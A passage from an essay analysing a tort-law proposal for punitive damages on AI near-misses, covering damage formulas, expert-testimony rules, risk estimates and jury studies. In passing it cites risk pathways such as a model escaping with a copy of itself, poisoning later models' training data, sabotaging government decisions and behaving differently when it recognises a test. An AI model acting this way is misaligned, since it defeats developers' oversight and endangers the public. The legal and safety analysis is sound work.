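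Only expected harm fits Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. It also fits his claim that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can reach harms 1,000 times the largest insurable one. In the example, the near-miss is 1,000 times as likely as the disaster that kills a million people, so that disaster accounts for a thousandth of its $10 trillion in harm, or $10 billion of the $810 billion. The other $800 billion comes from extinction, which is 100,000 times less likely than the near-miss.

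His clinical trial example, however, follows the actual harm. He writes that if the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the defendant would pay a millionth of the value of human extinction across the related injury cases. He does not adjust for the chance that the trial might have gone smoothly.

Dividing by the 10% applies the standard multiplier from Polinsky and Shavell's rule, but with the probability of a near-miss in place of the probability of having to pay, since courts can make a developer pay for the risk only if a near-miss occurs. If developers released ten such systems, they could expect one near-miss, and the damages in that case would have to cover the risk from all ten.

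Using expected harm would give the jury another difficult number to estimate. It would also give the developer a reason to argue that its system had always been likely to hurt someone, because the award would fall from $810 billion to $162 billion if the chance of the near-miss was 50% instead of 10%. But by arguing this, the developer might also prove that it was reckless. The plaintiff would get a larger award by arguing that her injury was a fluke. If a legislature adopted the formula, it should say which meaning it intends.

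### What goes into the total

The size of *N* also depends on where uninsurable risk begins. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in the draft of his article, but he told AXRP that he would start closer to $10 billion, where current policies stop. Later estimates are closer to the lower figure. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover, fully or almost fully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance in the low tens of billions and counts a collapse of critical infrastructure among the losses above that limit.

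The choice of threshold makes no difference in the worked example, because both disasters would cost more than $1 trillion, but it matters for disasters that fall between the two thresholds. Suppose the system also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 20,000 people, a loss of $200 billion and an expected harm of $200 million. With a $20 billion threshold, the $200 million is included in *N*. With a $1 trillion threshold it is excluded, on the assumption that the developer would compensate the victims if the disaster happened. But if the developer and its insurers could raise only $20 billion, they would pay $20 million on average, and nothing would deter the developer from imposing the other $180 million of expected harm.

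A threshold that is too low causes the opposite error. If a developer has $20 billion of cover and the threshold is $10 billion, it will pay twice for the risk of a $15 billion disaster, through *N* when there is a near-miss and through compensation if the disaster happens. To avoid this, *N* should include only the part of each loss that the developer could not pay. Weil seems to intend a simple cutoff, with the whole of any larger loss counting towards *N*. With $20 billion of cover, the two methods differ by 0.2% for a $10 trillion disaster. For a $25 billion disaster, the counted loss is $5 billion if only the unpayable part is included and $25 billion with the cutoff.

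The extinction figure counts only people alive today, but Weil told AXRP that he wants the law to make developers feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well. How much that adds depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which one reduces the value of a loss for each year it lies in the future. Suppose that without the extinction 130 million children would be born each year, roughly the present number, and that each life is worth $10 million. Extinction then costs a further $1.3 quadrillion a year. With a discount rate of 3%, *N* rises from $81 billion to about $124 billion, and with 1% it rises to about $211 billion. With no discounting, the next thousand years of births alone would raise it to about $1.4 trillion.

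A jury would have no obvious way to choose between these numbers, and the choice could multiply the award by 17. Leaving out future people is easier to defend in court, but it undercounts the loss if their lives matter. Tort judgments also tend to value lives lower than agencies do, and if a court used $5 million per existing life, *N* would fall to $40.5 billion. Weil regards the lower value as a quirk that the law should correct.

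### Suppressing the warnings

Developers might respond to such awards by preventing the near-misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Dividing by *CT* in the formula reduces this incentive. Suppose a developer cuts the compensable harm from $50 million to $25 million without changing *N*. The remaining plaintiffs still share $81 billion, and the woman with $2 million of harm receives $6.48 billion instead of $3.24 billion. Weil points out that the developer would save on punitive damages only by eliminating the compensable harm entirely.

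But a developer can also make the near-miss less likely. Suppose it reduces the chance from 10% to 1%. If *CT* means actual harm, its expected punitive damages fall from $8.1 billion to $810 million. If *CT* means expected harm, the award after a near-miss rises from $810 billion to $8.1 trillion, so the expected award stays at $81 billion. Nobody could collect either award in full, however. Either one would take everything the developer had, and the larger one would be imposed only a tenth as often. Suppressing the warnings would therefore reduce the developer's expected loss under either meaning.

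Weil's main answer is the elasticity, which affects the kind of precaution a developer chooses. Suppose a cheap filter on the system's output would have prevented half of the $50 million of harm, and that this half has an elasticity of 0.2. Only retraining the system would have prevented the other half, which has an elasticity of 1. The average is 0.6, so the first group of victims receives $13.5 billion and the second $67.5 billion. Installing only the filter would have reduced the uninsurable risk by about a fifth, to $64.8 billion, all of which would have gone to the second group. Retraining that halved the second group's injuries would have halved *N*, to $40.5 billion.

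This works only if some of the injuries are closely connected to the catastrophic risk. If every injury has an elasticity of 0.01, the average is also 0.01, so *EP/EA* is 1 for each injury and the plaintiffs still receive the whole $81 billion. The developer then has a strong reason to prevent these injuries, even though preventing them would do almost nothing to reduce the catastrophic risk.

Weil proposed a stricter test for choosing cases in a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The test is whether the cheapest way of further reducing the plaintiff's kind of harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula could reflect this test by multiplying by *EP* and dropping the division by *EA*. With an elasticity of 0.01 throughout, the total would then be $810 million.

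The stricter rule does not charge developers for the whole risk, so it would deter too little whenever the available lawsuits are only weakly connected to the catastrophe. But it avoids making developers spend heavily on the wrong precautions. The word "further" also helps, because once a developer has installed the filter, the next cheapest way to prevent injuries may be to retrain the system, which would raise the elasticity of the remaining injuries.

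### When the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody will know these inputs precisely, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe could easily be off by a factor of ten. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the $3.24 billion award.

| Input | Value in the example | Award if ten times smaller | Award if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $360 million | $32.04 billion |
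| Chance of a million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $3.204 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $324 million | $32.4 billion |
| Total compensable harm (*CT*) | $50 million | $32.4 billion | $324 million |
| Plaintiff's harm (*CP*) | $2 million | $324 million | $32.4 billion |
| Relative elasticity (*EP/EA*) | 1 | $324 million | $32.4 billion |

The chance of a disaster that kills a million people has little effect on *N*, because extinction contributes 80 times as much. The experts at a trial would therefore argue mostly about extinction, the outcome for which they have the least evidence. An error about the plaintiff's harm is less worrying, because juries estimate such harm in every injury case and the ratio stays at 1,620 to 1 whatever they decide.

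Errors in several inputs at once have a much larger effect. If the chance of extinction and the relative elasticity are both ten times too high, and *CT* is ten times too low, the award is about $3.2 trillion. With the opposite errors, it is $3.6 million, and the ratio of 1.8 to 1 would look like that of an ordinary punitive award.

Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates can be rough and noisy as long as they aren't systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That is right in principle, but an award that is too high by some factor raises the average more than an award that is too low by the same factor reduces it. If half of all juries awarded ten times the correct amount in the plaintiff's case ($32.4 billion) and the other half awarded a tenth of it ($324 million), the average would be about $16.4 billion, five times the correct amount. Juries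 would have to guess low more often than high for the average to come out right. A developer that could not pay the larger award would face a lower average, which might be too low.

Awards that are too high lead companies to take wasteful precautions, as doctors do when they order unnecessary tests for fear of malpractice suits. Companies also raise prices and sometimes stop selling useful products, such as vaccines and small aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell described these effects in a Supreme Court brief that they filed with the Cato Institute (2006) in a tobacco case. They also opposed larger awards against richer companies, because a company will spend $100 on a safety device to avoid $200 in damages whether its annual profits are in the thousands or the billions. Weil's formula is consistent with this, since it does not include the defendant's wealth.

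Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. He proposes that the government insure the uninsurable risks and charge each developer a fee for every training run. The fee would depend on a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn rewards for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted.

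Calculating such a fee would not require *CT* or the elasticities, and the fee would not depend on a near-miss happening. The calculation would still require the probability of extinction and the value of the lives at stake, so it would be just as sensitive to a tenfold error in either. Weil objects to charging in advance because nobody can tell how risky a system is when its developer releases it, and an injury reveals more. In the worked example, the developer would owe Trout's fee of $81 billion before it knew whether the system would work.

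## Proving the probability of a catastrophe in court

In the worked example, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of human extinction accounts for $80 billion of the $81 billion total. Nobody has observed such an event, so the plaintiff would need experts to support that probability, and a judge would first have to decide whether the jury could hear their testimony.

### The estimate a reasonable developer would have made

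Under the rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the plaintiff would have to prove what probability of catastrophe a reasonable person in the developer's position would have estimated at training or release. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure, and would let the jury choose one within the range that reasonable people could have reached. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, would apply to the estimate, so the plaintiff would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. For example, a jury can be quite sure that a risk was about one in a million.

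A court would have to estimate the risk from a single release, which is a much narrower question than the one people usually argue about. An estimate that AI has a 5% chance of ever causing extinction covers every system that any company or government will build. If that 5% were spread evenly over 1,000 releases, each would carry a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction, or $4 trillion of expected harm. Reaching the one in a million used in the worked example would take 50,000 releases. There is no good reason to spread the risk evenly, though, since most people who worry about extinction expect it from systems more capable than today's.

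Weil's rule on the date of the estimate weakens one of his own arguments. He prefers juries to regulators partly because a jury has seen how the system failed, but his rule requires the jury to leave that failure out of its estimate, which removes most of the advantage. Weil would still let evaluators use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, and the failure may help them show what a competent test would have found before release.

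That last kind of evidence is familiar from negligence cases. Engineers testify about which tests a careful company runs, and employees and documents show what the company did. The hard part is estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that evidence.

### The rules for expert testimony

Federal judges have screened expert testimony since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about a morning-sickness drug. They consider whether the expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably.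 The amendment was a response to judges who had admitted experts with thin support and left the jury to decide whether that support was adequate.

Even if expert testimony passes Rule 702, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Federal judges apply both rules even to injury claims under state law, which often reach federal court because the parties are from different states.

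Some state courts, including those of New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that specialists generally accept the method. That could be harder to satisfy, since no method of estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is generally accepted. California has its own rules, and in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) its Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who put a small dental-implant company's lost profits at $200 million to over $1 billion, on the theory that the company would have become a world leader. The court considered this speculation, and estimates of AI risk vary far more widely than the expert's did.

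### Stuart Russell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he helped found, led to a ruling on testimony of this kind in 2026. Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business, and his expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell, and its lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

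In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Russell to testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway, but excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them. His report had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them. She held that an expert may not simply relay what others have said out of court, and that under Rule 403 the danger of prejudice from unsupported probabilities substantially outweighed their value.

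Prejudice had been one of OpenAI's main arguments. Local News Matters reported that at the hearing its lawyer said Russell had estimated a risk of 1% to 3% a year for ten years, and warned that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families. (Compounded, that is a 10% to 26% chance over the decade.) Russell's testimony before trial was more cautious. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, and he answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He could not say where the widely quoted figures came from. He was more confident about the level of risk that humanity would accept, which he put nearer 1 in 100 million a year.

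The judge kept to her ruling at trial. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that she added that a federal court might one day try the safety risks of AI, but "that is not this trial". The jury then found that Musk had sued too late and never reached the merits, according to Fortune (2026).

One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and its reasoning would apply only partly to a near-miss case. Extinction was a side issue in that dispute, which was about a charity. Under Weil's formula, extinction would determine almost the whole award in a near-miss case. Testimony about its probability would therefore have much more probative value to weigh against the prejudice, though it would frighten jurors just as much.

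The same order also shows how a court can admit a rough estimate. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted method. The judge admitted the estimate because Wazzan had explained the four factors behind it and why each mattered, and because the circumstances were new. She left the jury to decide whether he had chosen convenient factors, but she relied on an appeals decision from before the 2023 amendment, so other judges may be stricter on that point. A plaintiff in a near-miss case would therefore want an expert who gives her own estimate for the particular system and can explain each step, because reading out a list of famous people's estimates would probably fail.

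### Surveys, forecasts and famous names

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The highest of these estimates is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026).

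| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcomes, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causing extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causing extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
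| AI specialists, 2022 | AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | The "existential threat" | More than 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2026 | AI causing extinction within a century | 99.9% |

A defence lawyer could easily challenge the first two rows. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The survey put the two questions to different groups of researchers, whose answers evidently depended on the wording. Another problem is that agencies have a standard value for a death but not for "disempowerment".

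Surveys have one advantage under Weil's rule, which is that the jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated, and the opinions of informed people are direct evidence of that. Surveys offered for this purpose are arguably not hearsay, since the plaintiff would be proving that specialists held these views rather than that the views were true. But nobody asked the respondents about the defendant's system. The expert survey behind Trout's proposed fee would come closer to what a court needs, with questions such as how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a given disaster within a given time. A plaintiff could commission a similar survey after the injury, but by then the respondents would have read about the injury, which could bias their answers.

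Forecasting panels, unlike most surveys, can offer an error rate. Forecasters answer many questions that resolve within months, so a judge can see how often they were right. However, their record on AI is poor. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in 2025. Skill at questions that resolve soon also does not show that anyone can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 3% by 2100. The two groups had months to persuade each other, and their estimates still ended up far apart.

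An individual expert, by contrast, can study the defendant's system and explain her reasoning under cross-examination. But most public statements by experts are not estimates that a jury could use. If an expert told an audience that the risk of an AI takeover within a few years was high, she would have given no number, and takeover is not the same as extinction. As a witness, she would have to say which systems she meant, how much of the risk came from the defendant's, and how she knew. Experience can qualify a witness, but in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

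### Evaluations added up pathway by pathway

Weil prefers evidence from tests of the system itself. Evaluators would list the pathways by which it could cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each pathway, some tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and others the probability that the system would take it if it could. Multiplying these two probabilities together and then by the size of the harm gives the pathway's expected harm, and adding up the pathways gives *N*.

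Such a calculation could produce the probabilities in the worked example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system is able to carry out an attack that kills a million people, and a 1% chance that it would do so if able. Multiplying them gives the 1 in 10,000 chance that contributes $1 billion. If the corresponding chances for extinction are each 1 in 1,000, their product is the 1 in a million chance that contributes $80 billion.

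Weil calls the sum a lower bound because the evaluators will have missed some pathways. That is true only if the estimates for the listed pathways are right. They could easily be too high, for example if they ignore the chance that somebody stops the system. If safeguards would stop nine in ten attempts on every pathway, the $81 billion falls to $8.1 billion.

Evaluations are the most promising of these kinds of evidence under Rule 702, because other people can repeat them and check the results. They are much better at measuring capability than what a system would choose to do. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such trials. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million clean trials. Even then, the figure would apply only to situations like the test, and a system that recognises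 a test may behave differently outside it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists both problems among the limits of its own methods. An opposing lawyer would cite it to challenge any expert who inferred a probability of extinction directly from a test score.

### What a developer's own documents can prove

Some developers already assess their models in roughly the way Weil suggests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed eight pathways separately, including a model escaping with a copy of itself, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions inside major governments. Such a report would be valuable to a plaintiff because it shows which dangers the company had considered by a particular date, and the hearsay rule does not exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them.

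Developers' risk reports state their conclusions in words, so they do not supply a probability. The headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rate the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and call unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". If "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the expected harm would be $80 trillion, and if it meant 1 in 1,000,000, it would be $80 billion. A change in a rating may be more useful than the rating itself. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A plaintiff would ask whether the company should have seen the higher risk before it released the model that hurt her.

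The evaluation group METR reviewed the August report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July, which they called their best guess. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

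Anthropic would quote this review's best guess, and a plaintiff would quote almost everything else in it. The review supports a low central estimate with a wide range around it, but gives no figure for either. It is also a light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Because it dates from October, it can show what a careful reader would have concluded from the company's evidence, but not what anyone had told the company by July. To avoid the objection that succeeded against Russell, the plaintiff would need to call one of the reviewers, or an expert who had done her own analysis.

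METR had already criticised the February report on another subject, the risk from AI automating research, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). For the August version, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

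Outsiders see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A court could order a developer to hand over such material in confidence, which would let the plaintiff's experts see more than METR's readers can. The material still might not settle much, since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

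### Reactors and toxic chemicals

Nuclear regulators have estimated the probability of rare disasters for half a century. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps, such as a pipe breaking and then a pump failing to start, and combines the probabilities of those steps. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US government commissioned, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor operates. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

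The commission still uses the method to find a plant's weak points and to compare designs. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three of the Fukushima reactors. The study's figure would predict one, though the comparison is loose because the study covered only two American designs. Weil's pathways have the same structure as these assessments, but pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Nobody has a comparable record of how often capable AI systems choose to attack people, though incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are a beginning.

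Toxic-exposure suits show how courts treat probabilities when money depends on them. The usual question is whether a chemical caused a cancer the plaintiff already has, and judges examine the expert's reasoning closely. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), a case about the weedkiller Roundup, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the exclusion of a doctor's testimony because the doctor had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause.

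Claims about a future illness are closer to Weil's proposal. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court considered people who feared cancer, but did not have it, after their water was contaminated. It generally allowed damages for the fear only if cancer was more likely than not, though it relaxed that requirement where the defendant had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It also let exposed people recover the cost of medical check-ups without proving that cancer was probable. California courts therefore sometimes make defendants pay because of a risk that has not materialised, but the damages cover present distress or actual medical bills. The probability of cancer helped decide whether a plaintiff could recover, but the court did not multiply it by the value of a life to calculate damages.

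### Whether the estimates are too speculative to use

Critics say that such numbers are guesses, and that a court should not award billions of dollars based on them. Weil answers that regulators need such estimates too, and must make them earlier, and that juries already decide technical questions with help from the parties' experts.

Weil is right that nobody can avoid estimating, but some decisions need more precise estimates than others. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require a $10 million precaution that would eliminate a system's extinction risk. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, the precaution is worth requiring if the risk is above 1 in 8 billion, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether it is one in a million or one in a thousand. A jury does need to know, because the award rises in proportion to the estimate, from $80 billion at one in a million to $80 trillion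 at one in a thousand. Weil's reply works better against people who would use the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

American courts accept rough estimates of damages when the defendant's wrong made precision impossible. In *Story Parchment v. Paterson* (1931), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court reasoned that denying all relief in that situation would be unjust. A developer that released a poorly understood system has a weak claim to benefit from that lack of understanding. Still, excluding every estimate of catastrophe would not leave a near-miss plaintiff without relief, because she would receive full compensation for her injury.

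A cautious court could tell the jury to use the lowest probability of catastrophe that a reasonable developer might have estimated. If the experts could agree only that the chance of extinction was at least 1 in 100 million, the annual risk that Russell thinks people would accept, *N* would be $1.8 billion instead of $81 billion. The plaintiff with $2 million of harm would receive $72 million. An award of that size would be much easier to defend on appeal, but it would charge the developer too little whenever the true risk was higher than the minimum, and the developers with the most dangerous systems would gain the most.

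## Instructing a jury, and what juries do

After a judge admits the experts' estimates, she must tell the jury how to turn them into an award. American juries set punitive damages without a formula. When researchers gave mock jurors a simpler formula than Weil's, most could not or would not use it.

### What judges tell juries now

In Florida, jurors may award punitive damages if clear and convincing evidence shows intentional misconduct or gross negligence, according to Vidmar's (2004) summary of the state's standard instructions in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*. To set the amount, they consider how bad the misconduct was, how much money the defendant has and any other relevant circumstances. California judges also tell jurors that there is no fixed formula. US Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained in a 1991 dissent that juries rarely hear anything more specific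 than "do what you think best". In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, the economist Viscusi (1998) quotes her at length to support his argument for abolishing such damages in corporate safety cases. Greene and Bornstein, in *Precious Little Guidance*, attribute the vagueness to the law of damages, which is deliberately ambiguous so that juries can fit an award to the circumstances.

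Weil's formula would remove most of that freedom. It includes neither the defendant's wealth nor how badly the defendant behaved, so a judge would have to tell jurors to ignore the two things she now asks them to weigh.

### An instruction for the formula

The easiest way to apply the formula would be a special verdict, in which jurors answer specific questions and the judge does the arithmetic. The judge would first settle the points that don't depend on the evidence: the value of a life, the size at which a loss counts as uninsurable, and whether the total compensable harm means expected or actual harm. She should also explain why the law charges for a disaster that did not happen. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, found in a simulated price-fixing case that jurors were more likely to follow instructions that came with explanations. The jurors would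 then answer these questions in order:

1. How much money would compensate this plaintiff for her injury?
2. How much compensable harm, in total, came from the same conduct?
3. In what ways could the system have caused an uninsurable disaster, and how many people would each have killed?
4. What probability would a reasonable developer have given each of these on the day of release, without knowing that this injury would happen?
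5. What could the developer most cheaply have done to reduce injuries like the plaintiff's further? If it had halved those injuries, how much would it have reduced the risk of disaster?
6. What is the answer to question 5 for the other victims' injuries?

In the worked example, the jurors would answer $2 million and $50 million, then a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 8 billion deaths. They would find the plaintiff's precautions as useful against disaster as everyone else's. The judge would calculate $3.24 billion from these answers.

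Juries answer the first question in every injury case. The fourth matters most, and jurors would have to answer it after hearing experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The last would require them to assess injuries to people who may not be in court.

### Whether jurors can use a formula

Polinsky and Shavell drafted a jury instruction for their rule, which needs only the compensatory damages and the chance that the defendant will have to pay. If that chance is one half, jurors double the compensatory damages. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi (2001) gave such instructions and a series of legal cases to 353 people eligible for jury service, and few reached the correct amount.

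Requests for a specific sum from the plaintiff's lawyer and media coverage of similar awards, in particular, led participants to abandon the formula and base their awards on the figure they had heard. Minority participants and those with less education were especially unwilling or unable to apply the formula. Viscusi concluded that awards would probably remain highly variable and unpredictable even if juries had an explicit formula to follow.

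Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, criticises the version of this test in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, a 2002 book by Viscusi and four co-authors. Participants read short summaries, answered alone, and could not add anything for retribution. The test also could not distinguish people who were unable to follow the instructions from those who refused. College graduates often followed the instructions, though a considerable number did not, which suggests that arithmetic was part of the problem. A special verdict would solve that part. But Viscusi's participants were given the probability, whereas a near-miss jury would have to choose it.

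An earlier experiment suggests how widely those choices might vary. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service about ten short injury cases. Participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, then named a sum in dollars. The researchers simulated juries by drawing twelve answers at random and taking the median. Between pairs of these juries, the ratings had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), while the dollar amounts had a correlation of 0.42. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the 2002 book, notes that law school admission test scores have about the same correlation with first-year grades as the dollar amounts had with each other.

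The researchers attribute the difference to the scales. The ratings had a top and a bottom, but dollar amounts have no upper limit. Probabilities pose a similar problem because there is no smallest one above zero. Moving from a 1 in 10 million to a 1 in a million chance of extinction adds $72 billion to Weil's total, but neither probability means much to most people.

### Whether they want to

*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) tested whether jurors would use a company's probability of having to pay if they knew it. Each of 699 people in Phoenix who were eligible for jury service judged three cases, involving a child who swallowed pills from a bottle with a defective safety cap, a botched leg operation and a car crash caused by faulty steering. In each case the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation, and the company made about $150 million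 a year. The researchers changed only the statement of how often companies pay in such situations. The table compares the average awards (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few huge awards) with what Polinsky and Shavell's rule would require.

| How often companies pay | Average punitive award | Award under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $1.01 million | $0.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $0.97 million | $1.8 million |
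| 1 in 100 | $0.89 million | $19.8 million |

The awards hardly changed, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Participants awarded about the right amount when companies paid one time in five, and about a twentieth of the right amount when companies paid one time in a hundred. The researchers had made the probability prominent and told participants that deterrence was one purpose of the award, but had not told them how to use the probability.

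The participants in a second study were 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economics of deterrence. They considered a case in which an employer's grotesquely reckless safety practices had severely injured a construction worker. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, but the judge cancelled the punitive award because the worker had essentially no chance of going uncompensated. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. Most also rejected a plan for higher tax penalties in a state with fewer tax inspectors.

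Sunstein says one lesson of his decade of research with Kahneman was that people are "intuitive retributivists". This is less of a problem for Weil than for Polinsky and Shavell, whose approach depends on a company's chance of escaping a lawsuit, which has little to do with how wicked it was. Gambling with other people's lives is wicked, so jurors might readily accept a large award for a near-miss. They would still have to increase the award with the risk, and the Phoenix participants did not adjust their awards to a number that changed twentyfold. There seems to be no recent replication of these experiments, and nobody appears to have tested Weil's formula on mock jurors.

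### Small probabilities and huge losses

One of Viscusi's experiments came closer to a near-miss. As Feigenson describes it, an accident had caused $10 million in losses, but there was a 90% chance that they could have been much worse, up to $100 million. Many participants based their awards on the worst case. A jury that did this in the worked example would treat extinction as certain and charge $80 quadrillion for it instead of $80 billion. Asking jurors separately for the size and the probability of each disaster should make that mistake less likely.

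Participants also paid too little attention to probability when they judged an airline that had declined to spend $2,000 fixing a cargo door. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version of the story. One version had a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in property damage, and another had a 1 in a million chance of a $1.5 billion disaster killing 290 people. Roughly three-quarters of participants wanted punitive damages when only property was at stake, compared with about 95% when the accident killed people. Viscusi considers all of these decisions to punish the airline mistakes, because the repair cost more than the expected loss. Feigenson replies that jurors may reasonably expect a company to spend slightly more than the expected loss when lives are at risk.

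About 90 judges answered the same questions. Roughly 30% of them wanted punitive damages overall, but 69% did in the version with 290 deaths. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2000) reports that judges did better than lay participants, whose errors were greatest when the probability was low and the loss large. Extinction is the most extreme case of such a risk.

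Juries may also punish developers for having studied the risk. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people about companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, and found that this analysis made punitive damages more frequent. In one set of cases, a car maker had left a defective electrical system unrepaired, and ten people a year burned to death. The median award was ten times higher if the company had first done a cost-benefit analysis. The geometric mean was only one and a half times higher, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Awards were higher still against companies that used a higher value for a life in their analysis, perhaps because respondents used that value as a starting point.

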